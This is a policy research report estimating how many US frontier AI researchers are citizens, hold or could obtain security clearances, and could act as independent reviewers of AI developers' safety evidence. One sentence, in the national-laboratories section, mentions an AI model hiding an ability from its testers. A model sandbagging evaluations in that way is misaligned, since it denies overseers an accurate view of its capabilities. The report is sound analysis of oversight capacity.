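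The fiscal 2021 total is not broken down by birthplace or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether foreign-born or Asian American applicants wait longer or fail more often. The DOHA decisions cannot show this either, because they cover only people whose applications had already raised concerns.

Even a breakdown of results by birthplace would not by itself show whether officials were biased. If Chinese-born applicants failed more often, the reason could be the rule about relatives in hostile countries, bias among officials, or both. A fair test for bias would compare people with similar family ties, finances and records. It would also have to count people who never applied because they or their employers expected a refusal.

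The guideline can also affect people born in the United States. In *ISCR Case No. 03-24867* (Matchinski, 2005), the judge refused a clearance to a former Eagle Scout who worked at a university-affiliated laboratory. His wife was a Chinese citizen who had family in China and travelled there for her academic work.

### What this means for an AI researcher

The engineer and the professor were not machine learning researchers, but their careers had much in common with those of AI researchers. The following is an informed guess at how officials would treat the usual features of an AI career.

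**Foreign co-authors.** The application form asks about close or continuing contact with foreign nationals to whom the applicant is bound by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". A researcher who has written six papers with a friend in Beijing should probably report that person. A co-author the researcher has never met, on a paper with 80 names, probably does not count. Deliberately omitting a close collaborator could hurt the application more than having one, because dishonesty is a separate ground for refusal.

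**Conference travel.** A few trips to well-known conferences should not be a serious problem if the researcher reports them. The government's case against the professor was about his companies and boards, not the conferences he attended in China. Repeated trips to see family are more of a concern because they are evidence of close family ties.

**Study and work abroad.** A Chinese degree does not seem to be a major obstacle in itself. The engineer had two, and the government's allegations against him mentioned only his parents and parents-in-law. Past employers probably matter more. In a case the Department of Defense (2017) published, the judge recorded that an applicant who had been a software engineer in India had never worked for the Indian government or seen its classified information. Someone who had worked at a Chinese AI company would probably face questions about the company's links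 to the state and about former colleagues.

**Property and shares.** A flat in Bangalore is unlikely to matter much for a researcher with a large American salary and shares in an American AI company. Shares in a Chinese start-up would be a bigger concern, but the researcher could sell them.

**Family** is the hardest feature to change. A researcher with parents in India or Spain has a good chance of approval if the parents have no government ties and the researcher has settled in the US. One with parents in China can expect a long process and probably a refusal, even after 20 years in the US. SEAD 4 lets officials approve a person despite a serious concern if they can manage the specific risk, so an agency that badly needs a particular expert could try to use this exception. Otherwise, the best hope may be for the parents to move to the US.

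## How many US-based AI researchers were born abroad, and how many are citizens?

About two-thirds of the researchers at US institutions who publish at the top machine learning conference earned their first degree abroad. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many are US citizens. Plausibly, 15% to 50% of researchers at the frontier labs are not citizens and so cannot hold a clearance.

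The range is wide because no public study measures citizenship among the people who train models at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Government surveys record the citizenship of new PhDs but don't identify this group separately. Studies of elite researchers record where they went to university, and studies of the labs count degrees, visas or founders.

### New doctorates

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, runs the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of people who receive research doctorates from American universities. The survey records citizenship, so analysts don't have to infer it from where a graduate grew up.

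Most American doctorates in computer science go to foreign-born graduates, according to an analysis of the NSF survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, cites this analysis in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) and also reports that foreign nationals earned more than half of all doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from 2015 to 2017. It seems to treat "foreign-born" and "foreign national" as the same thing, but a graduate who moved from Taiwan at the age of six and later became a US citizen is foreign-born and not a foreign national.

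The share also depends on which fields are counted. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* (2023) cites a lower figure for almost the same period, with international students earning 44% of STEM doctorates in 2017. The two figures, neither of which is specific to AI, probably differ because "STEM" has no fixed definition.

According to the National Foundation for American Policy, an immigration research group cited by VOA (2023), 70% of all US graduate students in AI-related fields come from another country. This higher figure includes master's students, who are more often international than doctoral students. Few people go straight from a master's degree to frontier research, so 70% is probably too high for the group that could review a frontier model.

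CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work* reports that around 90% of international AI PhDs remain in the US in the short term and more than 80% stay for at least five years. About 74% of the foreign-born graduates of top AI programs whom CSET surveyed planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when they could. This figure combines people seeking citizenship, which would make them eligible for a clearance, with people seeking only permanent residency, which would not.

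### The existing workforce

NSF also sponsors the National Survey of College Graduates, which covers people living in the US with at least a bachelor's degree. It counts naturalized citizens, permanent residents and people on temporary visas separately, which matters because clearance eligibility depends on citizenship.

The survey sorts people by broad occupation, so someone who trains frontier models falls into the same group as a computer scientist who has worked on databases for decades. Each respondent also represents several hundred graduates on average, so even if there were a few thousand frontier researchers, only a handful would be in the sample. The survey can show how often foreign-born computer scientists naturalize, but it cannot give a reliable rate for frontier researchers.

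The general naturalization rate probably overstates the share of foreign-born AI researchers who are citizens, because the field is young and has grown quickly. The Institute for Progress reports that employment of computer research scientists rose by 73% between 2015 and 2019, and the boom in language models came later. Many immigrants who have joined the field since then have not had time to become citizens.

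How long immigrants must wait to apply for citizenship depends heavily on where they were born. According to CSET, a Chinese AI professional in late 2022 had to wait about four years for an EB-2 green card, a common category for professionals with advanced degrees. Green card holders usually wait another five years before applying for citizenship, so someone from China who finished a doctorate in 2019 and immediately applied for a green card could expect to apply for citizenship in about 2028.

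Indian applicants faced much longer waits. Those whose turn came in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years, which implies at least 16 years from joining the queue to applying for citizenship. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, projected a 54-year wait for Indians who joined the queue in 2018.

Leading researchers may qualify for a faster green card category for people with extraordinary ability. But some people who could naturalize choose not to. Chinese and Indian citizens would lose their original citizenship, which gives those who expect to go home to care for a parent a reason not to apply.

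### Authors at the top conference

Most claims about where elite AI researchers come from go back to one project, the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, launched it in 2020. Its sample was researchers who had papers accepted at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious AI research conference.

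MacroPolo sampled NeurIPS authors, looked up where each had studied and now worked, and treated the country of the first degree as the country of origin. It called these authors roughly the top 20% of the field because NeurIPS accepted about a fifth of submitted papers.

The first edition covered 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, of whom 59% worked or studied at US institutions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that, of those at US institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the US, 27% in China, 11% in Europe and 11% in India. The remaining fifth had studied elsewhere. These figures are the source of the common statement that immigrants produce two-thirds of America's top AI research.

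MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) counts current graduate students, few of whom would be useful as senior reviewers. It also defines a "US institution" as one with its headquarters in the US, so a researcher in Google's Zurich office would count. The problem of including researchers abroad seems to have been small in 2019. MacroPolo estimated that 29% of top researchers studying or working in America had come from China, close to the 27% at US institutions.

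MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which used NeurIPS 2022, found that American- and Chinese-educated researchers together made up 75% of the top-tier talent at US institutions, up from 58% three years earlier. China accounted for 38% and the US for 37%, according to a New York Times article reprinted by WRAL TechWire as *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. The Chinese share rose sharply, but the foreign-educated share fell from 69% to 63% because the share from all other countries fell.

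Two groups have since applied the method to NeurIPS 2025. The Economist sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors and published its results in March 2026. Roughly 35% of the authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and about the same share had earned theirs in the United States.

The newest and largest count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. It traced more than 10,000 of the NeurIPS conference's 25,677 authors. The data come from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The team processed them with AI coding tools and had people check the results.

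Carnegie's summary does not state what share of US-based authors took their first degree in the US, but the share can be estimated from its other numbers. Of all the authors traced, 13% took their first degree in the US, and 89% of those worked there, so about 11.6% of the sample did both. The US employed 34% of the sample, so about 34% of US-based authors had a US first degree (11.6 divided by 34). This is very close to The Economist's figure.

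| Conference | Source | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 31% | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 37% | 38% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | About 35% | About 35% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | About 34% (calculated) | Up 4 points since 2022 |

The percentages are shares of authors at US institutions or, in Carnegie's data, of authors working in the US. The American-educated share has stayed near a third throughout, and its small changes may be due to chance. The 2019 sample had only about 400 authors at US institutions, so the 31% could be off by four or five points either way. Carnegie's numbers for 2022 also differ from MacroPolo's originals, with 46% of top researchers working in the US rather than 42%. In the two 2025 counts, Carnegie found that 57% of all authors had started in China, and The Economist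 found 51%.

It is less clear how well NeurIPS authors represent frontier researchers. The Economist points out that Chinese researchers may have stronger incentives to present there, since academic promotions often depend on it, and that leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little. The conference has also grown from 1,428 papers in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025, so having a paper accepted is a weaker sign of being at the frontier than it was.

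There is some evidence that the US educated a larger share of the very top AI researchers than of top researchers generally. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives MacroPolo's 2022 results for roughly the top 2% of researchers worldwide, of whom the US had educated 28% and China 26%. In the top 20%, the US had educated 18% and China 47%. If frontier labs hire mainly from the top 2%, their foreign-educated share could be well below two-thirds.

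### The disputed 38% and 70%

In MacroPolo's tracker, which used NeurIPS 2022 papers, 38% of top AI researchers working in the US were educated in China. Some recent accounts misstate what the 38% measures. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), for example, credits MacroPolo with the finding that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China. It also credits MacroPolo with the finding that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

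The altered version matches a page headed *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labeled "Version 3.0", on a website that uses MacroPolo's name. There are good reasons to distrust the page. MacroPolo said in its closing notice that its site was now an archive and would carry no new work. The same domain also hosts *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, an article dated June 2020 that contains results from NeurIPS 2024.

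The numbers in "Version 3.0" also conflict with the real tracker. It puts the share of top China-educated researchers who stay in China at only 11%, down from 16% in 2019. MacroPolo's own figure for 2019 was 34%, and Carnegie's for 2025 is 69%. The page's 38% and 72% figures should not be used, regardless of who rewrote it.

CSET's figure of "roughly 70 percent" describes an unusual group of highly ranked researchers. *Voices of Innovation* listed the top 100 AI researchers at US institutions between 2010 and 2021 by number of papers, by number of citations and by h-index (a measure that combines the two). The three lists contained 217 different people. CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources showed that 152 of them, or 70%, were "foreign-born or foreign-educated".

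The definition covers anyone who was born, attended high school, or earned any degree abroad, so it would include an American from Ohio with a doctorate from the University of Cambridge. CSET partly offset this breadth by excluding ambiguous cases, and it made no claim about anyone's immigration status.

Just Security dates the 70% figure to July 2023, but the papers behind it appeared from 2010 to 2021. Most of the researchers were over 45, and many were late in their careers or retired. About 74% had worked mainly at universities. CSET thinks most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated ones arrived before 2010, so a large majority could have become citizens by now. The list may therefore have one of the lowest non-citizen shares even though its foreign-born share is one of the highest.

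### Why a first degree is a poor guide to citizenship

Sheehan, who worked on the original tracker, and Zhuang call the country of a researcher's first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". It is an even rougher proxy for citizenship, and using it can make the count of US citizens too high or too low.

The tracker's larger error is probably counting US citizens as foreigners. A researcher who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1998, earned a doctorate at Stanford and became a US citizen in 2012 still counts as Chinese. An American who went to college in Toronto counts as Canadian.

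Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up gives an idea of how many people could be in this position. Of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in the 2019 sample who had been at US institutions, 87 were still at one in late 2025. Forty of the 87 were professors at American universities and 41 worked for American companies. Some were already senior in 2019 and have probably naturalized. Others were students then, and many of them would still be waiting if a green card took four years and citizenship five more. The study doesn't report how many of the 87 are citizens.

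The tracker can also make the opposite error and count foreigners as Americans. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core team behind OpenAI's video model Sora, who grew up in China, finished high school in Nanjing in 2013 and graduated from Berkeley in 2016. The tracker would record him as American. Such cases may have become more common, because Chinese undergraduates in the US have outnumbered Chinese graduate students since 2014, and computer science is one of their most popular subjects.

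A first degree can also suggest the wrong foreign country. An Iranian or Chinese citizen who studied in Canada would appear as Canadian. This doesn't change whether the person can hold a clearance, but it matters for a Limited Access Authorization, which depends on the country of citizenship. Counting researchers with Canadian or British degrees would therefore overstate how many people might qualify for this authorization.

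### What is known about the frontier labs

Company-level figures on foreign-born staff are not public, according to Just Security. The labs must know at least roughly how many of their employees are foreign persons, since export rules require it. Anthropic had to work this out quickly in June 2026, when a government order made it cut off its foreign-person employees from two of its models, but it did not publish the number.

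The best official data cover one type of visa, the H-1B, which lets an American employer hire a foreign worker temporarily for a specialised job. The government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*).

This shows that Anthropic has relied on a substantial number of non-citizens, but not how many. The figure leaves out green card holders, recent graduates working on student visas and people on the O-1 visa for extraordinary ability, which suits well-known researchers. It may include people who have since left the company or obtained a green card, and it counts some people more than once if the data include renewals. Not all 219 are researchers, since the visa also covers software engineers and other professionals. Anthropic evidently considers its reliance on non-citizens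 a serious risk, since its filing for a planned stock market listing warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

The Economist found that 15% of 483 people credited by OpenAI as contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, compared with 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions. The difference is partly because the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, who are probably more often American. The share among OpenAI's researchers is likely to be higher than 15%, but the published figure doesn't separate them from other staff.

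According to a leaked list of the first researchers in Meta's "superintelligence" lab, half were from China. This evidence is more relevant because the list covers researchers doing frontier work. But it covers only one team, which Meta assembled by recruiting stars from its competitors. "From China" also does not indicate current citizenship, and some of these researchers may have been Americans for years.

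Studies of founders are the weakest evidence, although immigration advocates often cite them. Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 US companies (60%) on Forbes' 2025 list of top AI startups, according to an Institute for Progress analysis reported in Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms*. OpenAI is one of the 25 because of Elon Musk, born in South Africa, and Ilya Sutskever, born in Russia. Musk became a US citizen in 2002, and both men have since left OpenAI.

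Counting companies with at least one immigrant founder also makes immigrants' share of founders look larger than it is. An older CSET study of startups on the 2019 Forbes list found that 66% had an immigrant founder, but only 42% of the founders were immigrants. Arithmetic alone would produce this gap, because if every company had two founders, each with a 42% chance of being an immigrant, 66% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder.

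Some definitions also include the children of immigrants. According to VOA, NFAP (2023) found that immigrants or their children had founded nearly four in five of the 43 major American AI companies on a later Forbes list. Immigrants' children who were born in the US are citizens from birth and can apply for a clearance like any other citizen.

### From foreign-educated to non-citizen

Converting these figures into a non-citizen share takes three numbers: the share of researchers who are foreign-born or foreign-educated (F), the share of that group who are now US citizens (c), and the share of everyone else who are not citizens (u). The last number covers people like Wang, if they have not naturalized. The non-citizen share is then

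F × (1 − c) + (1 − F) × u.

About 65% of NeurIPS authors at US institutions have a foreign first degree (F). The other two numbers are assumptions, but MacroPolo's 2019 data help to limit the first, which is the share of this group who are citizens. International students made up nearly 20% of America's top-tier researchers that year, and very few of them would have been citizens. If this still holds, the 65 of every 100 authors with a foreign first degree include about 20 students and 45 people with jobs. If half of the 65 were citizens, more than 70% of those with jobs would have to be citizens, which seems close to the maximum. If 15% were citizens, only about 22% of those with jobs would have to be, which seems close to the minimum. The assumed range for u is 5% to 15%.

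The assumptions differ for the leading researchers CSET studied because they are older. Here c is 60% to 90%, since most of the foreign group probably arrived before 2010. CSET found no foreign birth or education for the others, so u is zero.

For researchers at the frontier labs, even F is uncertain, so the estimate uses a range of 30% to 65%. The upper value is the same as for NeurIPS authors. The lower value is based on the GPT-5 contributor list, where 15% have Chinese degrees. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, a little over half of those with foreign first degrees earned them in China. If the same ratio applied to the GPT-5 contributors, about 28% of them would have studied abroad, which is rounded to 30%. This is probably too low for researchers, because the list includes marketing and design staff. The assumed citizen share is 25% to 60%, higher than for NeurIPS authors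 because the labs employ fewer students, and u is 5% to 10%.

A reasonable single guess is that about a third of the labs' researchers are not US citizens. This assumes that half were educated abroad, that 40% of those are citizens, and that 7% of the rest are not. The range could be wrong for a lab that resembles Meta's team more than OpenAI's list. Both figures count green card holders as non-citizens, so the share who are foreign persons under export rules is smaller.

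| Group | Foreign-born or foreign-educated (F) | Assumed citizens among them (c) | Assumed non-citizens among the rest (u) | Non-citizen share, to the nearest 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions | 65% | 15–50% | 5–15% | 35–60% |
| CSET's leading researchers, 2010–2021 | 70% | 60–90% | 0% | 5–30% |
| Researchers at frontier labs | 30–65% (assumed) | 25–60% | 5–10% | 15–50% |

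## How many frontier AI experts are cleared, or could be?

Probably fewer than 100 people in the US both hold a security clearance and have recent hands-on experience with the most capable AI models, though the number could plausibly be as low as 20 or as high as 300. Another 1,100 or so people with that experience are citizens who could plausibly get a clearance. Perhaps only 50 of them could become cleared outside reviewers within a year, because most work for an AI developer and many of the others would not want the job.

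These estimates are rough, and most of the inputs are guesses. Requiring citizenship cuts the pool by about a third, and excluding people who work at AI developers or own shares in them cuts it much more.

### No one seems to have counted

No one appears to have published a count of cleared people with frontier AI expertise. The closest work is the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could bring in outside AI experts during an emergency. It draws on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, and concludes that government AI teams are generally small and overextended, and that most of the relevant expertise is outside government.

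The study recommends that each agency inventory its own AI security experts and their clearances, so agencies presumably had no such inventories in November 2025. A year later, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announces a fellowship to place technical and policy experts in federal offices quickly, because of an "urgent shortage" of staff who understand AI security.

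An outsider would struggle to count the frontier AI experts who hold clearances, because it would require matching government clearance records with AI companies' records of what their researchers can do. The government probably doesn't record who has trained or evaluated a frontier model, and the companies have little reason to publish which of their researchers are cleared.

### The total number of clearance holders

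A total of 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on October 1, 2019, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances. About a third of them, 1,384,060, were eligible for Top Secret.

Officials had given 2,949,756 of these clearance holders access to classified information. The other 1.3 million were eligible but had no current access. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, says they may be retired, unemployed or in a job that needs no clearance. A scientist who recently left a national laboratory for an AI safety non-profit could be in this second group, and might be ready to review a model much sooner than a new applicant.

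The 2019 total seems to be the latest that comes directly from an official report. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) still used it. A jobs-site guide, *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), gives 3.7 million for the end of fiscal 2023 and credits a later ODNI report. That figure may be right, but it is second-hand. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal 2025, but it doesn't state that all of them held clearances.

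A newer official total might not be reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit, checked data that seven agencies had to send ODNI for one quarter of 2024. Of 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population, 14 were inaccurate, nine of them by at least 50%, and another 10 were incomplete. ODNI compiled its 2019 total differently, from three clearance databases with the duplicates removed.

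If 85 clearance holders have frontier AI expertise, they are about one in 50,000, so for AI reviews it hardly matters whether the total number of clearance holders is 3.7 million or 4.2 million.

### Where cleared AI researchers work

The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, is the obvious place to start counting. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), calls it "tiny" and gives its funding as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If it spent all of that on staff who cost $200,000 each, it could employ 50 people. It probably has fewer AI experts than that, since testing models also costs money and some of the staff will be managers or policy experts.

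The center has had trouble keeping leaders, too. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. Before Burns finished onboarding, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). Fall resigned a few months later, and in November the center still had no permanent director.

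The center can also borrow people. It leads a taskforce called TRAINS, which tests AI models for national security risks and includes experts from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Many of these experts probably have clearances, but they still work for their home agencies, so adding them to the estimate would count them twice. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites outside experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers.

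The NSA probably has more cleared technical staff than the Commerce center, but how many have frontier expertise is less clear. The agency does not appear to publish the size of its AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center. The center's stated mission is to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry (NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*), which describes the work of cybersecurity specialists as much as the work of people who train or interpret models. But the NSA runs the government's classified tests of models' cyber abilities, so at least some of its staff must have evaluation experience.

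National laboratories employ thousands of cleared scientists, and many of them now use frontier models. Anthropic has announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory will give more than 10,000 staff access to advanced AI. Very few of those staff would count as frontier AI experts, because using Claude to write simulation code does not teach a physicist how to tell whether Claude is hiding an ability from its testers.

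Defense contractors and federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and RAND, are another likely source of cleared experts. The Institute for Law & AI lists both centers among the places with essential expertise. RAND researchers helped write *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting frontier models, though their clearance status is not public.

AI developers may employ the largest group of cleared experts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises cleared engineers to help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". This is the clearest public sign that a developer has, or soon will have, cleared safety researchers, but OpenAI gives no number. Anthropic has built Claude models for national security customers, and Claude runs on classified networks through the software company Palantir, so some of Anthropic's staff presumably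 have clearances too.

Developers also hire people from the CIA and the FBI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes jobs in corporate security and in "internal risk", which involves watching the company's own staff. A former intelligence officer in such a job may well have a clearance, but probably couldn't judge an interpretability experiment. The same is true of most of the retired officials on the companies' boards and advisory councils.

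The table gives a guess at how many people in each group have both frontier expertise and a clearance at any level. Every number in it is assumed.

| Where they work | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department's CAISSI | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| NSA | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| National laboratories | 4 | 15 | 50 |
| Defence contractors and federally funded research centers | 5 | 15 | 60 |
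| Frontier AI developers | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Universities, non-profits and evaluation companies | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| **Cleared now** | **20** | **85** | **300** |

The guess for the developers is the least certain, because a single large defence contract could lead a company to get dozens of researchers cleared. The NSA figure could also be far too low, because the agency may train large models of its own with researchers who don't publish their work.

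In the middle case, 55 of the 85 do not work for a developer and could in principle serve as outside reviewers. Most of those 55 have full-time jobs with the government or its contractors, so they could review a developer's evidence only if their employers assigned them to it. Some would be cleared only for evaluations classified Secret.

### How many people could do the review

The other estimate counts people in the US who have frontier expertise but no current clearance, and who could judge a developer's safety evidence without much supervision. It excludes most machine learning researchers, including many excellent ones who have never worked with the largest models.

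According to the Institute for Law & AI, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have hundreds of people researching how to make models safe and secure. This could mean hundreds at each company or hundreds in total, and the companies have probably hired more since November 2025. Some people who train models could also review another company's evidence, even if they have never worked on safety. The estimate therefore assumes 1,500 suitable people at the developers, with a range of 600 to 3,500.

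Non-profits and evaluation companies such as METR and Redwood Research are much smaller, so the assumed number for them is 250 (100 to 600). Universities have thousands of AI researchers, but few can train a frontier model or examine its internal workings, so the assumed number for them is also 250 (100 to 900). The total is 2,000 people, with a range of 800 to 5,000.

### From expert to cleared reviewer

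Six things reduce this number. The first two determine who could get a clearance, the next three who would be available as an outside reviewer, and the last who could start within a year:

- *c*, the share who are US citizens;
- *a*, the share of those citizens whom the government would approve;
- *i*, the share who are independent, with no job at an AI developer and no significant financial interest in the one under review, or who could end those ties within a year;
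- *w*, the share who would accept the vetting and the secrecy if the pay were good enough;
- *p*, the share of those willing people who would also accept the pay actually on offer;
- *t*, the share who would get their clearance within about a year of starting.

With *N* for the number of experts without a clearance, the formulas are:

Clearable in principle = *N* × *c* × *a*

Cleared reviewers within a year = *N* × *c* × *a* × *i* × *w* × *p* × *t*

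| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *N*, experts without a clearance | 800 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Assumed, from loose descriptions of developers' staff |
| *c*, citizens | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 | Estimated non-citizen share at frontier labs |
| *a*, approvable | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Assumed |
| *i*, independent | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Assumed, from where experts work |
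| *w*, accept vetting and secrecy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Assumed |
| *p*, accept the pay | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Assumed |
| *t*, cleared within a year | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Assumed, from average processing times |

The government refuses very few clearance applicants overall, but AI researchers probably have more trouble than most, partly because many of the naturalized ones have parents abroad. The Institute for Law & AI thinks drug use may also disqualify people or discourage them from applying, especially in Silicon Valley.

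An approval rate of 85% seems reasonable for researchers who are citizens, though it would be lower for a team with many naturalized members from China. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that it might be impossible to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people a government AI project would want, since nearly half of top researchers come from China. That figure is close to the share for researchers worldwide, but the share at US institutions is a little over a third. Many of those people are not citizens, so the formula already excludes them through *c*.

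Three-quarters of the assumed population work for the developers. Someone at Google could in theory review Anthropic's evidence, but Anthropic would hardly want to show its training methods to a competitor. Of the remaining people, about a quarter of the total, some still own shares from a previous job at a developer, so the middle value for independence is 20%.

A strict rule that barred anyone whose employer takes developers' money would exclude still more people, including some of the most experienced evaluators. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that three of its writers work for Irregular, a company that sells model evaluations and audits to frontier labs. This is not unusual, since audited companies usually pay their auditors. The low value of 10% allows for such a rule. The high value of 40% would require either letting some people review their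 employer's competitors or having many researchers leave the developers and sell their shares.

Federal conflict-of-interest rules can cover stock options, restricted stock and similar interests, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that few people want to give these up for a short government appointment. Restrictions after the appointment could also get in the way of their next job. Selling may now be easier at Anthropic. Constantin reports that the company listed its shares in November 2026, and listed shares are generally easier to sell than shares in a private company.

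There seems to be no public survey of how many frontier researchers would apply for a clearance. The application asks about their friends, travel, finances and drug use, and once cleared they could not publish what they learned. Some would refuse on principle to work with intelligence agencies, while others would be eager to see the evidence. The middle value of 50% is a guess.

Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even a typical AI specialist, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Jobs that require a clearance don't generally pay well by AI standards either. Cleared professionals averaged $126,125 in total compensation in 2025, and those in intelligence roles at agencies such as the CIA averaged over $170,000 (BriefGlance's *Security Clearance Compensation Hits Record High Amid Federal Workforce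 Turmoil*).

Government pay is less of an obstacle here because the formula has already excluded most people on frontier-lab salaries through *i*, and professors and non-profit staff are used to earning less. A review that lasts a few weeks also doesn't require anyone to live on a government salary. The estimate therefore assumes that 60% of otherwise willing people would accept the pay.

### Can it be done within a year?

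A straightforward application for a security clearance, even Top Secret, can take less than a year. In the last quarter of fiscal 2024, clearances for the Defense Department and its contractors took an average of 138 days for Secret and 249 days for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs. Two years earlier, the averages were 95 and 121 days.

Real waits are often longer than such averages. The government's targets cover only the fastest 90% of cases, and GAO found that much of the data published from 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took. The official measure also left out the time applicants spent filling in and correcting the form, which could add as many as 15 days.

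An expert joining the government must be hired as well as cleared. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and the Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take from six months to over a year. The two waits can overlap, because an agency can start the investigation once it has made a conditional job offer. But in September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

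Temporary eligibility and AI could speed up the clearance process. DCSA can grant temporary eligibility to contractors' staff, and it completed about 91,200 of these interim determinations in fiscal 2025. It is also looking at AI for its background checks, and one of its officials said that advanced AI can cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours (DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Neither would help much if officials objected to an applicant's foreign ties, since those cases usually take well over a year.

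The estimate assumes that *t* is 70% and that an agency or cleared contractor is ready to sponsor every suitable person on the first day. Without sponsors, no new reviewers would be cleared after a year, however many experts were willing.

### The results

With the middle values, 2,000 × 0.67 × 0.85 gives about 1,140 people who could in principle be cleared. Multiplying by 0.20 for independence, 0.50 for vetting and secrecy, and 0.60 for pay leaves about 68. Of these, 70%, or about 48, would have a clearance within a year.

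| Result | All low values | Middle values | All high values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared now, including developers' staff | 20 | 85 | 300 |
| Clearable in principle | 280 | 1,140 | 4,040 |
| Clearable, independent and willing | 3 | 68 | 1,160 |
| Clearable, independent and willing, within about a year | 1 | 48 | 1,050 |

The first row comes from the earlier table of workplaces. The others exclude anyone who already has a clearance, so nobody appears in both.

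The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty, because the guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a more realistic range for the last row is about 10 to 190. But some of the errors may be related. For example, if researchers distrust the government more than assumed, fewer would accept the secrecy and fewer would accept the low pay.

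After a year, the 48 new reviewers and the 55 already-cleared people who don't work for the developers would total about 100. They could staff several small review teams if the government released its own people for the work. Each specialty would have far fewer people. For example, only a handful might know interpretability methods well enough to check someone else's results.

### Does citizenship cut the pool most?

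The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. With every factor at its middle value, the estimate is 48 reviewers within a year. The last column shows the result if the factor excluded nobody.

| Factor | Reviewers at low value | Reviewers at high value | Reviewers if the factor excluded nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *N*, number of experts | 19 | 120 | n/a |
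| *i*, independence | 24 | 96 | 239 |
| *p*, pay | 24 | 72 | 80 |
| *w*, vetting and secrecy | 29 | 77 | 96 |
| *t*, time | 27 | 62 | 68 |
| *c*, citizenship | 36 | 61 | 71 |
| *a*, approval | 39 | 53 | 56 |

The biggest source of uncertainty is the number of experts, so a survey of who has done frontier AI work would improve the estimate more than better citizenship data would.

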